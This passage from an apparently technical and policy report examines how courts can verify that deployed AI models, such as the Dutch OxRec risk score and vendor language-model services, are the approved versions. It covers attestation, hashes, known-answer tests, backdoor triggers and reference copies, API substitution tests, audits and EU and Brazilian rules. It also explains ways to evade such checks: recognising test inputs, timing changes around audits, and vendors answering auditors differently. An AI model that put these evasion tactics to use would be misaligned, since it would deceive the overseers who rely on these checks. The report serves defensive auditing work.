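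Watching the error counts is worthwhile too, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand.

### Attestation and protected memory

Attestation gives a court a way to check which software started on a machine it does not control. It works in steps:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip or the processor records a hash of each piece of software before it runs.
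2. The court's checking program sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The court checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved version.
5. If they match, the court releases the key that decrypts the weights. A machine with altered software never gets a usable copy.

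The signed statement covers only what the machine hashed. If the machine hashed the operating system and the program but not the weights, someone can replace the weights and the check will still succeed. The approved program therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the statement. Even then, the statement would not show a change made in memory after loading.

Protected-memory processors reduce that gap. They encrypt a virtual machine's memory and block even the server's administrator from accessing it. AMD and Intel sell server processors that do this, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to graphics cards, beginning with the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of under 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for the largest models. The court has to rent or buy suitable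 hardware and maintain a list of approved hashes, which changes with every software update.

The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation that passes the check. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a remote intruder or the hosting company's ordinary administrators have not tampered with the model, but weaker evidence that a technician alone with the server has not. Encryption also may not reveal a flipped bit. Lin and colleagues list memory with its own integrity checks among the hardware remedies for attacks like theirs.

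### Proofs that an output came from given weights

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) ask how the recipient of a prediction can know that it came from the audited model. They suggest combining a public register of audited models with cryptographic evidence for each output.

The vendor first publishes a commitment, which works much like a hash and fixes the weights without revealing them. For a given input, the vendor then supplies the output and a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce it. The court checks the proof without seeing the weights. If a flipped bit in memory altered the output, the vendor could not construct a valid proof for it, because the committed weights give a different result.

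Making such proofs takes far more computing than making the prediction. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a court with 50,000 cases a year would keep one machine busy for about 17 months. Newer methods are faster, but commercial models may be many times larger. The proof usually applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, so the vendor has to run that same version in daily use. Someone can still change the standing instructions or the text extracted from the petition if these are not part of the proven input.

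A court that runs OxRec or a similar score on its own computer doesn't need a locked container or attestation, because a clerk can recompute any prediction from the published formula. Attestation becomes worthwhile when the court's own model runs on somebody else's machines. If the vendor also keeps the model secret, the court should ask for attestation in the contract.

Proofs make most sense for single disputed outputs. The vendor can produce a proof months later if it kept the exact input, the settings and any random numbers used to choose words. When a defendant challenges a risk score from a secret formula, even a slow proof would cost little compared with the hearing.

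## Testing whether the running model is still the approved one

Signed files and locked containers make a model harder to change, but the court still needs to find out whether someone has changed it. The table lists five tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What the court needs | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the stored file again | The file and the signed manifest | Changes in memory |
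| Check the weights in memory | Access to the running machine | Changed thresholds or instructions stored elsewhere |
| Known-answer test | Inputs with outputs recorded at approval | Changes that affect none of those inputs |
| Comparison with a reference copy | A second machine running the approved version | Faults that both copies share |
| Accuracy on past cases | Real outcomes, or labels from lawyers | Small falls, and errors that cancel out |

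### Checking the file and the memory

To repeat the hash check, a program reads the model file, computes its hash and compares the result with the signed manifest. At one gigabyte a second, the program can check a 131-gigabyte language model in just over two minutes, so a court can run the check every night. The check should run from a separate machine, because an intruder who controls the model's own machine can make a local check report success.

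If a court has the model file, comparing its hash with the approved model's is more reliable than rerunning inputs with known outputs, although documentation from the AI security company Dreadnode calls rerunning the most reliable way to audit a model file. A hash reveals a change to any weight, even one that affects no test input. Outputs can also differ between two machines with identical weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

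The program can also hash the copy of the weights in memory. That copy may have a different format from the file, so the court has to record a separate hash for it at approval. If the program checks once an hour, a flipped bit can affect predictions for up to an hour before the program detects it.

Some researchers want the hardware to check weights continuously. *SANAI* (2026) puts check bits in the lowest bit of the weights, where they have little effect on the calculation. In a test on 100 images, the checker raised no false alarms, and it raised an alarm on all 100 when the weights lacked the check bits. *SILK* (2026) reports that its checks add 0.41% to the running time of a small language model, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional method. Both are research designs, so a court would have to wait for products that use them.

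### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs fixed inputs through the live model and compares the outputs with those recorded at approval. The test measures only agreement with the approved version, so testers don't need to know the correct answers.

Suppose a change alters a share q of all outputs. One random input misses the change with probability 1 − q, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of detection, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

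$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Share of outputs changed | Inputs needed | Changed outputs in 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 | 10,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 |

For small shares, the number of inputs is about 3 divided by q. Even 2,995 inputs are little work for a text classifier.

The Dutch OxRec software gave a different category for general reoffending than the Inspectorate's corrected calculation for 21% of input combinations. Testing 13 random combinations would therefore have had a 95% chance of exposing a difference. But the expected answers would have had to come from the published formula, because the software had contained its faults from the first day.

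Comparing unrounded percentages is much more sensitive than comparing categories. OxRec's wrong drug parameter changed the category of very few people, but it changed every drug user's percentage for general reoffending. If half the test people are drug users, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one person whose percentage is wrong. For a risk score, reusing the invented people who each differ from a baseline person in one fact works even better, because they expose a change to any single parameter. Adding a few people on the category boundaries will expose changed thresholds.

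With a neural network, the court can test extra inputs from groups that a saboteur might target. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 70% to 40% in a group that made up 2% of cases, so at least 30% of the group's outputs, or 0.6% of all outputs, must have changed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one changed output, the court would need 498 inputs drawn from all cases, but only nine from the group.

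If the court tests the model with the same 100 inputs every day, it has a 37% chance of missing a change to 1% of outputs, and if it misses the change on Monday it will miss it on Tuesday as well. The court can avoid this by recording the model's answers to several thousand inputs at approval and drawing a fresh 100 of those inputs each day. After a week, the chance of having missed the change is below 0.1%.

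The test inputs should look like ordinary cases and reach the model by the same route. Otherwise, an insider could recognise them and send them to a clean copy of the model, while sending everything else to the altered one. For a classifier of appeals, this means submitting whole PDFs, which also tests the text extraction and the file of labels.

### Inputs near a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the point at which a model switches from one answer to another. A small change to the model can change its answer for inputs close to that point. With the wrong drug parameter, a drug user whose correct risk is 80% still gets the label "high", but one whose correct risk is 50.1% drops to "medium". A single well-chosen test case would therefore reveal the error, even to a tester who could see only the label.

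Finding such inputs for a neural network takes more work. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) tried several methods on three small networks that recognise handwritten digits. One method altered an image very slightly until its label changed, which left the image just across a boundary between labels. Another made small random changes to all the weights and kept the images whose labels changed. The simplest used images made of random black and white pixels. The training data contained no such images, so training did not constrain where the boundaries lie among them.

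They then altered the networks, for instance by rounding the weights, retraining briefly or setting small weights to zero. These changes altered the labels given to ordinary test images less than 2% of the time. The table compares this rate with one of their higher results for slightly altered images, and also includes a separate backdoor experiment. The last column applies the formula above.

| Change to the network | Test inputs | Share that changed label | Inputs for 95% detection |
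|---|---|---|---|
| Small weights set to zero | Ordinary images | Under 2% | At least 149 |
| Small weights set to zero | Slightly altered images | 79% | 2 |
| Backdoor | Ordinary images | 5.2% | 56 |
| Backdoor | Random pixels | 46% | 5 |

The numbers in the last column are probably too low for boundary inputs. The formula assumes that inputs react independently, but several inputs near the same stretch of boundary are likely to react together or not at all.

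Some changes were too small for these tests to detect. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the smallest weights of one network to zero, accuracy fell by 0.02% and none of their 100 chosen inputs revealed the change. With a slightly smaller change, they measured no loss of accuracy on the 10,000 test images. A hash of the weights would have detected both changes.

They also tested five much larger networks on photographs of faces, where the chosen inputs reacted up to 15 times as often as ordinary ones. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) later refined the choice by using inputs where several boundaries meet, and *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) did so by looking for steep boundaries. Both methods need only the classifier's label. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of sensitive inputs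 to language models accessed through a vendor's service.

### Backdoors and the reference copy

A backdoor is designed to change a model's output only when the input contains its trigger. If no test input contains the trigger, q in the formula is 0 and the probability of missing the change is 1, however many inputs the court uses. If one petition in 10,000 contained the trigger, a random test would need 29,956 petitions. A saboteur can also choose a trigger phrase that appears in no petition until the saboteur wants to use it.

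The random-pixel result gives some hope of detecting a backdoor, because installing that one also moved other decision boundaries. A more careful saboteur might move them less, so a court can't rely on these shifts to reveal tampering.

A reference copy is a better defence. The court runs the approved version on a second machine, sends it the same live cases and compares the outputs. The first petition with the trigger should then get different results from the two copies. This works only if the saboteur installed the backdoor after approval, since otherwise both copies contain it. It also requires the court to compare every case. If the court compares a random 5%, a trigger used once has a 95% chance of going undetected. Comparing every case is affordable for a classifier, but it roughly doubles the computing bill for a large language model.

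Language models present another difficulty, because the same version can give different outputs to the same input. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, distinguish two causes. First, the program normally picks words partly at random, but setting its "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero makes it always pick the most probable word. Second, the probabilities themselves fluctuate slightly, because a server processes each request together with other people's, which affects the calculation, and because successive requests may go to different hardware.

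The approved model may propose different outcomes when run twice on the same case, so the court has to measure how often this happens. If the outcomes differ in 5% of cases and a change to the model raises this to 8%, the court needs about 720 cases to have a 95% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a model whose outputs never vary, 99 inputs would give the same chance of detecting a change that affects 3% of outputs. With draft rulings, the court should compare the proposed outcome, the amounts and the articles of law cited, because the wording will differ even if the model has not changed.

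### Measuring accuracy instead

Outcome tests need far more cases. Suppose a model's accuracy was 70% and the court wants to notice a fall to 68%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the standard formula gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30} + 0.842\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32}}{0.70 - 0.68}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}300$$

This assumes that the court knows the old accuracy exactly. If it has to estimate both figures from samples, it needs about 6,600 cases in each.

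A change to the model can lower accuracy by two percentage points only if it alters at least 2% of the predictions. A known-answer test with 149 inputs would have a 95% chance of detecting such a change and would give the result the same day. Checking predictions against actual reoffending would take 3,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in accuracy. The Dutch probation service used OxRec often enough to collect that many cases in about four weeks, but it would then have to wait two years to learn who had reoffended, and would make some 87,000 further assessments in the meantime.

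Accuracy can also stay the same while the model changes, as in the ten-person example. Judging the approved version itself still requires outcome tests.

### Models behind a vendor's service

A court that uses a commercial language model has no model file to hash, and the vendor may change the model, its standing instructions or the hardware without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention that altered standing instructions reached users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees, which would make them tampering in the sense used here.

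One test for changes to a running model sends it the single letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test averages these over several requests and checks whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain. On 290 deliberately altered versions of five models, it reached an AUC of 0.915, meaning that a changed model would get a higher test score than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time. Hourly requests would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

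They then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, all but three of them in models whose weights are public. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the suspected changes were real. The method also works only on services that return probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services did.

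A newer method reads only the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, apply the boundary idea to language models:

1. Set the temperature to zero and send many very short inputs, three times each.
2. Keep the inputs that produce more than one answer. Two tokens are almost tied there, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.
3. Record 50 answers to each of five such inputs.
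4. Later, ask for three new answers to each and compare them with the record.

One input would not be enough, because if two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row with probability 1/4. The probability that this happens by chance on all five inputs is about one in 1,000.

The method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next-best method that reads only text reached 0.61. It was a version of the test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares two sets of replies statistically. In a 23-day trial on 53 live services, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirmed one in its changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

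Partial substitution is harder to detect. A provider can save money by sending, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this with 200 requests, costing less than $0.16. It calculates how unlikely each reply would be from the advertised model, corrects for settings that shift all the replies together, and counts the replies that remain very unlikely. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the rates were 42%, 33% and zero. In the setting with a zero rate, the substitute was an older release of the same model, and doubling the number of requests did not help.

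On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. That is acceptable for a single audit, but weekly audits at this rate would produce three or four false alarms a year. A court should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't test Claude or Gemini. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation because it compares the service with an authentic copy on the tester's own machine.

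*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The tester asks the service for random numbers and compares the replies with those from a trusted service. This works because models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. A court that buys Claude through a reseller could use Anthropic's own service for comparison. The tester first runs a small trial to find out how many requests are needed for a reliable result. For pairs of models that the trial had shown to be distinguishable, the method detected a substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of the replies came from another model, with 1.7% false alarms.

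Testers can also use the replies to estimate what share comes from the substitute model. Suppose 2% of the trusted service's replies look unusual, compared with 60% of the substitute's and 19.4% of the suspect service's. The substitute's estimated share is then (19.4 − 2)/(60 − 2), or 30%.

None of these alarms proves that someone has swapped or sabotaged a model. Zhang and colleagues also compared services that offered the same model, and their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed this to differences in how the providers rounded the weights and ran the calculations. Passing a test doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that a statistical test covers only the samples used in it. A provider could also recognise one-letter test requests and answer them from the original model. Mixing in requests that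 resemble ordinary court work makes the test harder to recognise but costs more.

### Updates that the court has authorised

An authorised update changes the model's hash and may change some known answers. The court then has to find out whether the new version is worse, which normally means labelling thousands of cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to avoid most of this labelling.

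To measure a change in accuracy, the court can run the old and new versions on the same cases and check only those where they disagree. If both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 appeals, and clerks read those files and find that the old version was right in 150, the new one in 110 and neither in 40. The new version was right in 40 fewer cases out of 10,000, so accuracy has fallen by 0.4 percentage points.

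Sometimes the clerks need not read any cases, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of cases on which the versions disagree. If the court tolerates a fall of up to one percentage point and is confident that the versions disagree on fewer than 1% of cases, it can accept the update at once. As a rough guide, the known-answer formula requires 299 random cases without a disagreement for 95% confidence. Balachandran's method uses stricter limits so that the court can check the results after every case and stop as soon as they are clear.

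He tested the method mainly on simple classifiers for text and images, with a tolerance of one point. It needed no labels for 56% of the harmless updates. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. It caught 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by two points or more, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 trials. With language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, it caught about 92%.

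For a risk score, the court can run the approved and running versions on people released more than two years ago, whose outcomes it knows. But this comparison shows only whether predictions were right or wrong. Two versions can match on every person's category but give different percentages, so calibration needs a separate check. Balachandran extends the comparison to some measures of this kind, but not to free text such as draft rulings.

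The court also has to choose which disagreements to label before it knows how they turned out. Labeling mainly appealed cases will bias the estimate. A changing caseload also causes errors. In simulations of this, the method's 95% intervals missed the true average in 6% to 16% of runs, although restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases largely solved the problem.

A tolerance of one point can hide serious harm to a small group. The sabotage in the earlier example lowered total accuracy by only 0.6 points, so an update with the same effect would pass. Balachandran's method can test each group separately, and a court should do this for any group it has reason to worry about. Small losses can also add up, since ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points would lower it by nine points. Comparing every new version with the first approved one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal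 the total loss.

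## Regular audits and the rules that require them

Automatic tests are only as trustworthy as the people who run them, because an administrator who can change a threshold may also be able to change the test, its expected answers or the address that receives its alarms. An audit is a periodic inspection by someone from outside the department that runs the model. The auditor checks who can change the model, what they have changed, who can sign a new version, and whether the approved version was right.

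### What an audit adds to automatic tests

The approved version of the Dutch probation service's OxRec software already contained faults, so no hash check could have exposed them. The Inspectorate found them because it could read the program code and interview the IT staff. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, it also reports that the service had too few software tests to catch such mistakes and that no single person or body was responsible for its algorithms.

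A defence lawyer could also have found the faults. The formula is public, the client knows most of the thirteen answers it uses, and every advice report states the resulting percentage. The Inspectorate found OxRec estimates in 97 published rulings, a few of which gave percentages, but apparently nobody had recalculated one.

Checking whether the approved version was right means checking both that the formula is valid for the people it is used on and that the software follows the formula. Researchers had tested the OxRec formula on Dutch data, but the Dutch service's software did not follow it. The service also uses three scores, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate found no faults in their software, but nobody had tested STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on a Dutch population. A programmer can check the software in days, while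 checking the formula takes a follow-up study.

Before such a study, the auditor should write down which measure will decide the result. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, in which each side chose a different definition of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others, and the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups.

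To check access rights, logs and keys, the auditor mostly compares lists that different people keep. Suppose that since the last audit the signing device has recorded signatures for 15 new versions, the change log shows 14 going into service, and the court has written approvals for 13. Then at least one version went into service without approval, and at least one other has a valid signature but isn't in the log. The unlogged version may have failed its last test, or it may be an altered copy that somebody is keeping for later.

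The comparison works only if the people under audit can't edit all the lists. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams usually see the whole system, outside auditors and regulators see parts of it, and researchers and the public see only the outputs. This is a problem for detecting tampering, because the people who see the most are also best placed to make the change. A court's audit office should therefore be able to see everything the IT department can, without being able to change it.

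### Evidence to ask for

| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the stored model the approved one? | A copy of the files that the auditor takes and hashes on a separate machine | The IT department offers a printout of hashes instead |
| Are the thresholds and standing instructions the approved ones? | An export of the settings table, made while the auditor watches | The export differs from the one in the signed manifest |
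| Who can change the model? | A list of every account with write access, including vendors and backup staff, with dates of last use | Shared passwords, or accounts of people who have left |
| What has changed since the last audit? | Logs from a server that the model's administrators cannot edit | Gaps in the log, or changes without an approval |
| Who can sign a version? | The signing device's own record and the names of the keyholders | One person can sign alone |
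| Do the alarms work? | A test copy in which the auditor changes one weight and one threshold | No alarm, or an alarm that nobody reads |
| Can the court explain old predictions? | Twenty past predictions, which the auditor reproduces from the stored inputs and version | The numbers differ, or nobody knows which version was running |
| Does the software follow its source? | The published formula and an independent program that implements it | The only reference is the court's own code |
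| Do the predictions come true? | A recent study on the court's own population, with calibration for each group | The latest data are more than ten years old |
| What may the vendor change? | The contract, notices of past changes, and the right to inspect | The vendor may update the model without notice |

Recalculating old predictions is probably the best use of an auditor's first day. Correctly recalculating a single OxRec prediction would have revealed an error, because the software's percentages were never exactly right.

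An auditor should also find out how staff use the output, because this determines how much harm a changed model can do. The Dutch software displays OxRec's result and immediately asks for the probation officer's own judgement. Some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed said that the score counts as much as their own assessment and can decide doubtful cases.

### How often to audit

Suppose someone changes a model at a random moment and the next check finds the change. On average the change then lasts half the interval between checks. If a change to OxRec put 21% of the 43,500 assessments a year in the wrong category (the Inspectorate's figure, which serves here only as an illustration), the average number of wrong categories before discovery would be

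$$43{,}500 \times 0.21 \times \frac{T}{2}$$

where T is the interval in years.

| Time between checks | Wrong categories, average | Wrong categories, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One year | about 4,600 | about 9,100 |
| Three months | about 1,100 | about 2,300 |
| One month | 381 | 761 |
| One week | 88 | 176 |
| One day | 13 | 25 |

In the worst case, the change comes just after a check.

Few checks catch everything. If each one detects the change with probability p, independently of the others, the change lasts on average

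$$T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A daily check that catches half of all changes lets through 38 wrong categories on average, compared with 88 for a perfect weekly check. So a court gains more from running a mediocre test often than from perfecting one it rarely runs. But this calculation fails if every check misses the same changes.

An insider who knows the timetable can also avoid the checks, for instance by altering a threshold on Tuesday and restoring it on Friday, before the weekly check on Sunday. If the court instead decides at random each day whether to check, with a one-in-seven chance, it has a 37% chance of catching a change that is in place for three of these decisions. However, random checks take longer to find lasting changes, which raises the average number of wrong categories from 88 to 163. Nightly checks avoid this trade-off, and a log that the insider can't edit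 would reveal the change afterwards.

Full audits take too long to be very frequent. The Inspectorate's investigation of the probation service lasted from January to October 2025. A sensible plan is to run the automatic checks every night, audit access, logs and keys once a year, and bring that audit forward when a keyholder leaves or the court changes its vendor. The software needs checking against its formula with every new version, including small ones. A study of outcomes every few years is realistic, because reoffending takes two years to measure. OxRec is overdue for one, because its only validation in the Netherlands used data from 2011 and 2012.

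### Bulgaria: auditors without full access

Bulgarian courts use software to assign each case to a judge at random. The software is not AI, but an insider can tamper with it in a similar way, by changing what the program does while the output still looks normal.

In November 2014 Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the judiciary, examined how Sofia City Court had picked the judge for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank. The court said internet problems had kept it from sending the council the record of the first selection. According to *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, a report by the national news agency BTA, the check found no evidence of such problems, and a council member spoke of serious suspicions of manipulation.

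The legal non-profit BILI inspected the case assignment software of three Bulgarian courts. *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible* concluded that someone could manipulate the programs at Sofia City Court and the Supreme Administrative Court without leaving a trace, but that the one at the Supreme Court of Cassation was secure enough. BILI had made few visits and received little information, so it asked for more thorough inspections. *Bulgaria* (2016) notes that the European Commission had advised the country in 2015 to make case allocation more secure and to investigate every suspicion of tampering rigorously.

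The courts later moved to a centralised system, and an outside firm audited its security. According to members of the council, cited in *Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opens an investigational proceeding linked to a report* (Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria, 2020), the audit found several high-risk weaknesses, some of which could allow unauthorised changes to the data. It also found that a user with access to one court could allocate cases in another, and that the logs showed suspicious activity from some internet addresses, apparently attempts to manipulate the system.

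But the firm had not received full access to the server or the firewall, which it needed to establish whether anyone had broken in. The auditors could therefore report that manipulation was possible and that someone might have tried it, but not whether anyone had succeeded. On 3 April 2020 a prosecutor and an expert went to the council's building to secure access to the firewall.

The outcome of the investigation is unclear and does not appear to have been widely reported. Six years after the first allegations, the main question remained unanswered because of the missing access. A court that hires an auditor should list in the contract the servers, firewalls, logs and accounts to be examined, and the auditor's report should name any that the court withheld.

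### Providers that answer auditors differently

When a model runs on a vendor's server, the vendor may recognise an audit and treat it differently from ordinary use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent ads and had deleted the results, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than users did.

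A provider can distort an audit with very few false answers. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often two groups receive a favourable prediction. With 400 test cases, half from each group, the provider can shrink the measured gap by one percentage point by changing two answers.

One defence is to include some cases for which the auditor already knows the model's ordinary answer, for example from normal use of the service. If the provider falsifies m of n answers and cannot recognise the k control cases, the probability of catching it is

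$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

With 20 control cases among the 400, the auditor has a 9.5% chance of catching a provider that falsifies two answers and an 88% chance of catching one that falsifies 40. The auditor therefore wants to force a dishonest provider to falsify more answers.

Godinot and colleagues do this by hiding which answers the auditor checks. The provider has to answer a much larger set of cases and commit to those answers. The auditor then retrieves some of them with a cryptographic method that conceals the selection, so the provider has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. The method requires no access to the weights and no change to the model.

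That paper is about fairness, but the idea applies to tampering as well. A court also has an advantage over most regulators because it is the vendor's customer. If the court stores every answer it receives in routine use, the auditor can ask the vendor to run a sample of last month's cases through the approved version, then compare the results with the stored answers. The vendor can't revise answers that the court already holds. For a language model, the comparison has to allow for normal variation between runs.

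### What the rules demand

None of the main rules in the European Union, Brazil and the US federal government explicitly requires proof that the model in use is the approved one. The US rules are two memoranda from OMB, the White House's budget office.

| Rules | Dates | Nearest requirement | Explicit proof of the running version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 for new high-risk systems such as reoffending scores; by 2 August 2030 for older ones that public authorities use | Logs, cybersecurity, monitoring after deployment | No |
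| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Adopted in March 2025 | Regular audits of high-risk systems, model version on screen | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025 | Risk management for high-impact AI in executive agencies | No |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Agencies had to update purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 | Contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality of language models | No |

### The EU AI Act

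The AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes its strictest duties on the systems it classes as "high-risk". These include systems that help law enforcement estimate a person's risk of reoffending and systems that help judges research or apply the law. The duties most relevant to tampering are in three articles.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. A log that names the model version would be much more useful to an auditor than one that records only times and users, but the article does not require a hash. Elsewhere the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so a court that audits once a year and keeps only the minimum will be missing half the year's logs at each audit.

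**Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its outputs or performance. This wording clearly covers an outsider who replaces the weights. It less clearly covers an administrator who quietly lowers a threshold, because that person has authorised access and may not be a third party.

Article 72 requires the provider, normally the developer, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. These data could reveal a large loss of accuracy, but much later than a known-answer test would.

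A regulator could reasonably argue that complying with Article 15 requires checking the integrity of the weights. Technical standards may eventually settle whether it does, since the Act presumes that a system built to an official European standard complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

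The duties for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, less than a month before that date. Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. But those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text.

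This exemption may discourage services from improving their models. The Inspectorate wants the probation service to retrain OxRec periodically. If retraining after December 2027 counts as a significant change in design, a service that retrains its model will have to meet the duties sooner than one that leaves it unchanged.

### Is OxRec an AI system?

These rules apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system as the Act defines one, and the Dutch authorities disagree about whether it is. The Inspectorate says it is, and classes it as high-risk. The Act bans predictions of crime that depend solely on profiling, but the ban does not cover OxRec because a probation officer makes the final assessment. The probation service told the Inspectorate that OxRec is not AI, because it does not keep learning while in use. The service had therefore taken no steps to comply with the Act.

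Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, reject the service's argument. The Act says an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adapting isn't required, and most machine-learning systems in use don't adapt.

They find the other half of the definition harder. An AI system has to "infer" from its input how to generate an output such as a prediction. The Inspectorate argues that OxRec does this because a program derived its parameters from the Swedish prison data. Bijlsma and colleagues consider two objections:

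- **OxRec may be too simple.** The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that do no more than a rule of thumb could, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines many risk factors, so this exception doesn't seem to fit.
- **OxRec may be statistics.** People chose its variables and how they combine, and the program worked out only their weights, whereas a neural network also finds its own combinations. But the same is true of naive Bayes, a simple method common in spam filters, which most people call machine learning.

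The guidelines favour a broad reading, but they are not binding. Bijlsma and colleagues think a narrower reading is also defensible and leave the decision to the EU's Court of Justice. A broad reading could bring much everyday statistics under the Act, for example in schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow one could exclude a score that affects people's liberty, which is the kind of use the Act lists as high-risk.

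They are also unconvinced by the Inspectorate's distinction between OxRec and the three scores for sexual offences. The Inspectorate exempts those scores because people devised their scoring rules, but the rules are also based on statistical research.

Whether lawyers call a formula AI or statistics should not matter for preventing tampering. A wrong parameter has the same effect on a prediction either way, and a service can check its software without waiting for a judgment on the question.

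### Brazil's Resolution 615

Of these rules, the CNJ's resolution is the most specific about courts. It requires regular audits and continuous monitoring for high-risk systems, and periodic review for low-risk ones. Before using a high-risk system, a court must set up automatic logs where technically possible, partly to identify malicious use. The court's internal system must also automatically record any use of generative AI to draft a ruling.

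The national AI committee may order audits, set their minimum frequency and define a standard technical procedure, which could include comparing hashes. The bar association, public prosecutors and public defenders are entitled to see audit reports and information about how a system is configured. If they have evidence that a system violates fundamental rights, they can ask the committee to consider an audit. This gives a defence lawyer who suspects a problem a way to seek an audit, which the Dutch rules did not obviously offer.

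The resolution requires courts, at least every 12 months and after any significant change, to review the version numbers that their case-management systems display. But courts do not have to prove which model is running, and somebody who replaces the weights can leave the version number unchanged.

The resolution protects training data more explicitly than finished weights. Developers must use version control and audit records to prevent changes to the data before training. They must also keep a copy of the data behind each relevant version, normally for at least a year after it becomes obsolete. For models, CNJ requires a secure environment and lists protection against "integrity failures" among the good practices. Courts could interpret this as a reason either to hash their weights or to buy a firewall.

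Audits don't have to include unrestricted access to source code. For purchased language models, a court can choose whether to demand an external audit or regular security reports.

### US federal requirements

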